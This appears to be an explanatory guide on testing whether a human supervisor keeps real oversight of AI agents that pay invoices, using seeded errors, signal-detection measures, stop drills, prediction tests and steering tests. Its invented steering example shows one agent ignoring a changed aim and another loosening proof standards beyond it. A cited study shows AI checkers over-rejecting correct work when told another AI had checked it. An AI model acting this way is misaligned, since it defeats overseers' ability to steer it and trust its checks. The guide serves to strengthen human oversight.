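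A *hit* is a faulty invoice that Ruiz rejects, and a *false alarm* is a sound one that she rejects. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

tendency to approve: *c* = −(*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)) / 2

A higher *d′* means she distinguishes faulty from sound invoices better. A higher *c* means she needs stronger evidence before she rejects an invoice. In the first month below, *z*(70%) is 0.52 and *z*(10%) is −1.28, so *d′* is 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80 and *c* is 0.76 / 2 = 0.38.

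| Invented results | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| Second month | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| A different second month | 55% | 19% | 1.0 | 0.38 |

Ruiz catches far fewer errors in the second month, but her *d′* hasn't changed. She can still tell good invoices from bad as well as before, but she has become more willing to approve them. A company that counted only hits might miss this and send her for training. It should instead find out why she approves more, perhaps by asking whether a manager has complained about late payments or the queue has grown. In the alternative second month, she catches more errors but has become worse at telling good invoices from bad. In that case, practice checking invoices by hand or a clearer display would make more sense.

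These figures need many cases to be reliable. A false-alarm rate of 2% is one rejection in 50 sound invoices, so one more rejection would double it. If Ruiz caught all 30 seeded errors, *z*(100%) would be infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the number caught and one to the total, which gives 30.5 / 31, or 98%.

Automated checkers need the same testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whether or not the recommendation came with an account of how another AI had supposedly checked it. But as that account became more detailed, one model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The rates for the two most advanced models barely changed. A company that tested its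 checker only with faulty invoices would not discover that it also rejected suppliers' correct ones.

### Signs that a reviewer has stopped reviewing

Between tests, the company can check its ordinary records for signs of failing attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes three signs, each of which can mislead.

The first measure is review time. If reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or take no longer for harder cases, that suggests reviewers are paying less attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of that gap may be the time it took to repair the fault. An experienced reviewer may also be quick for good reasons, and a slow one may have spent some of the time away from the task. Counting clicks and keystrokes would be a worse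 measure. People who resolved the fault spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking.

When reviewers disagree with or interrupt agents less often, the reviewers may be less attentive or the agents may be better. Seeded errors help distinguish these explanations because their number doesn't depend on how good the agents are. Green notes that some European guidance treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the software too often. But frequent disagreement doesn't prove that oversight is good. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants, which inflated detention rates.

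Reviewers should ask for further evidence more often when the stakes are higher. If Ruiz stops opening delivery records for the largest invoices, she has probably stopped reviewing those invoices. But she can open a record without reading it, and she may not need to open it if a better approval request already contains the information she needs.

Asking reviewers how confident they are is of little use. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had missed the fault. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more informative, but only when the researchers compared answers from the same person. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure, so the company has no good reason to monitor Ruiz with a smartwatch.

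### Stop drills and predictions

Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have knowledge and the power to intervene. A *stop drill* tests that power. At a time Ruiz doesn't know in advance, the systems manager introduces a fault into a batch of test invoices and starts a clock.

| Time | Stop drill (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The first faulty payment enters the 30-minute hold |
| 10:17 | Ruiz notices |
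| 10:19 | She presses stop |
| 10:26 | The last agent halts, after sending four more emails |

The halt came 26 minutes after the fault, so the hold would have kept all the money in the company. A drill that started when she pressed the button would have recorded only seven minutes and missed the 19 minutes before it. An announced drill would also understate the delay, because she would be watching for the fault.

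A drill on a quiet morning can also be misleading. If the drill took 35 minutes at the end of the month, 30 payments would go out at the usual rate of one every ten seconds. After each drill, the company should restart the run and check that no agent pays an invoice twice.

Asking Ruiz to predict what the agents will do next tests foresight, the third level of Endsley's situation awareness. The systems manager pauses 20 invoices, hides the agents' notes and asks her what will happen to each. If the agents would pay 18 of them, someone who always answers "pay" will score 90% without understanding anything. The set should contain ten invoices that the agents will pay and ten that they will hold or query. Guessing would then produce 15 or more correct answers only about one time in 50. A wrong answer isn't always her fault, since an agent may treat the same invoice differently on another run.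 Running each invoice through the agents a few times would show whether anyone could have predicted the outcome.

### Changing an aim to test steering

A supervisor could pass all these tests and still have no influence over the agents' goals. The company can test whether the agents track the supervisor's reasons by changing an aim and seeing what each agent does.

Suppose Ruiz changes "pay the oldest invoices first" to "pay small suppliers first". The systems manager runs the same 200 invoices through a test copy, once under each aim. Before looking at the results, they write down what should change and what should stay the same.

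| Agent (invented example) | What should happen | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Assigns small suppliers' invoices first | As expected |
| Intake | Reads invoices as accurately as before | As expected |
| Matching | Requires the same proof of delivery as before | Accepts weaker proof from small suppliers |
| Supplier correspondence | Answers small suppliers first | Still answers the oldest emails first |
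| Payments | Pays small suppliers first, within the same limits | As expected |

The average wait for small suppliers falls from nine days to five, so the change would pass a test of the final result alone, even though one agent hasn't followed the new aim and another has followed it too far. The company should also run the workflow twice with the old aim, to see how much the results vary when the aim stays the same. After testing the new aim, it should switch back to the old one to check that the agents return to their earlier behaviour.

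Baum and colleagues distinguish several kinds of failure that help explain such results. If Ruiz never wrote that the standard of proof must stay the same, that is a specification failure. If she wrote it but the software didn't pass it on in a form the matching agent could use, that is a translation failure. If the agent received a usable instruction and ignored it, that is a compliance failure. On their account, Ruiz is responsible for the first kind of failure and the system's provider for the other two. If nobody reads the results, that is an inspection failure, and whoever should have read them is responsible.

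### Objections to monitoring the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. The paper also warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. If the company rewarded long reviews, Ruiz could leave invoices open on her screen. If it rewarded disagreement, she could reject a few invoices at random.

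The small number of tests is another reason to keep these results out of Ruiz's appraisal. If she and Ben Okafor share the 30 monthly tests equally and she catches 11 of her 15, the interval for her catch rate runs from 48% to 89%, which is too wide to be a fair basis for a bonus. The company could let each of them see their own results and show managers only the combined figures, though with two supervisors either one can work out the other's score. It could also delete the individual records after a few months.

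The drawback of these precautions is that a company that never looks at individual results can't tell when one supervisor needs help. A reasonable compromise is for Ruiz and Okafor to agree beforehand that a long run of misses will lead to a break, retraining or a change of duties, but won't affect their pay.

Tests can also make supervisors careless, because someone who suspects that an odd invoice is "only a test" may treat a real fraud too lightly. Ruiz should know that the company plants errors but not which invoices contain them, and she should handle every suspicious invoice as if the money were at risk.

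### A protocol for the invoice workflow

When a test goes badly, making the agents ask for approval more often could make matters worse. If a lower payment limit sent Ruiz another 60 invoices a day at eight minutes each, she would need eight more hours a day, and she has only four in total. Reducing the agents' autonomy should usually mean having them handle fewer invoices or only prepare them, while other staff do the rest.

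The pass marks below are invented, and a company with more at stake should set higher ones.

| When | Test | Result required | If the result falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch, and after any change to a model, tool or permission | 120 seeded errors of several kinds, mixed with at least as many sound invoices | At least 84 errors caught, and no more than 10% of sound invoices rejected | The agents only prepare payments, and staff check and release them |
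| Every month | 30 seeded errors, judged together with the previous three months | *d′* of at least 1.5, and no lasting rise in *c* | For low *d′*, the agents handle only long-standing suppliers. For rising *c*, the hold becomes a full day while the company looks for the cause |
| Every month | One false change of bank details | Caught | The agents stop handling such requests, and suppliers have to phone a member of staff |
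| Every quarter, at a busy time | Unannounced stop drill | Every agent halts within the 30-minute hold | The agents process half as many invoices a day until they pass |
| Every quarter | 20 predictions | At least 15 correct | Any agent that Ruiz can't predict may only make proposals |
| Whenever an aim changes | Steering test | Every agent follows, and nothing else changes | The old aim stays in force, and any agent that failed may only make proposals |

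Review times, disagreement and requests for evidence aren't in the table because they are too ambiguous to draw conclusions from on their own. But a sudden change in one of them is a reason to run the next test early.

The systems manager runs the tests, but someone outside the team should choose the seeded errors, since the manager is responsible for the agents' permissions and might prefer errors that are easy to catch. A failed test reduces the agents' autonomy the same day, without a meeting. To restore it, the company must pass a repeat test and the finance director must sign the result.
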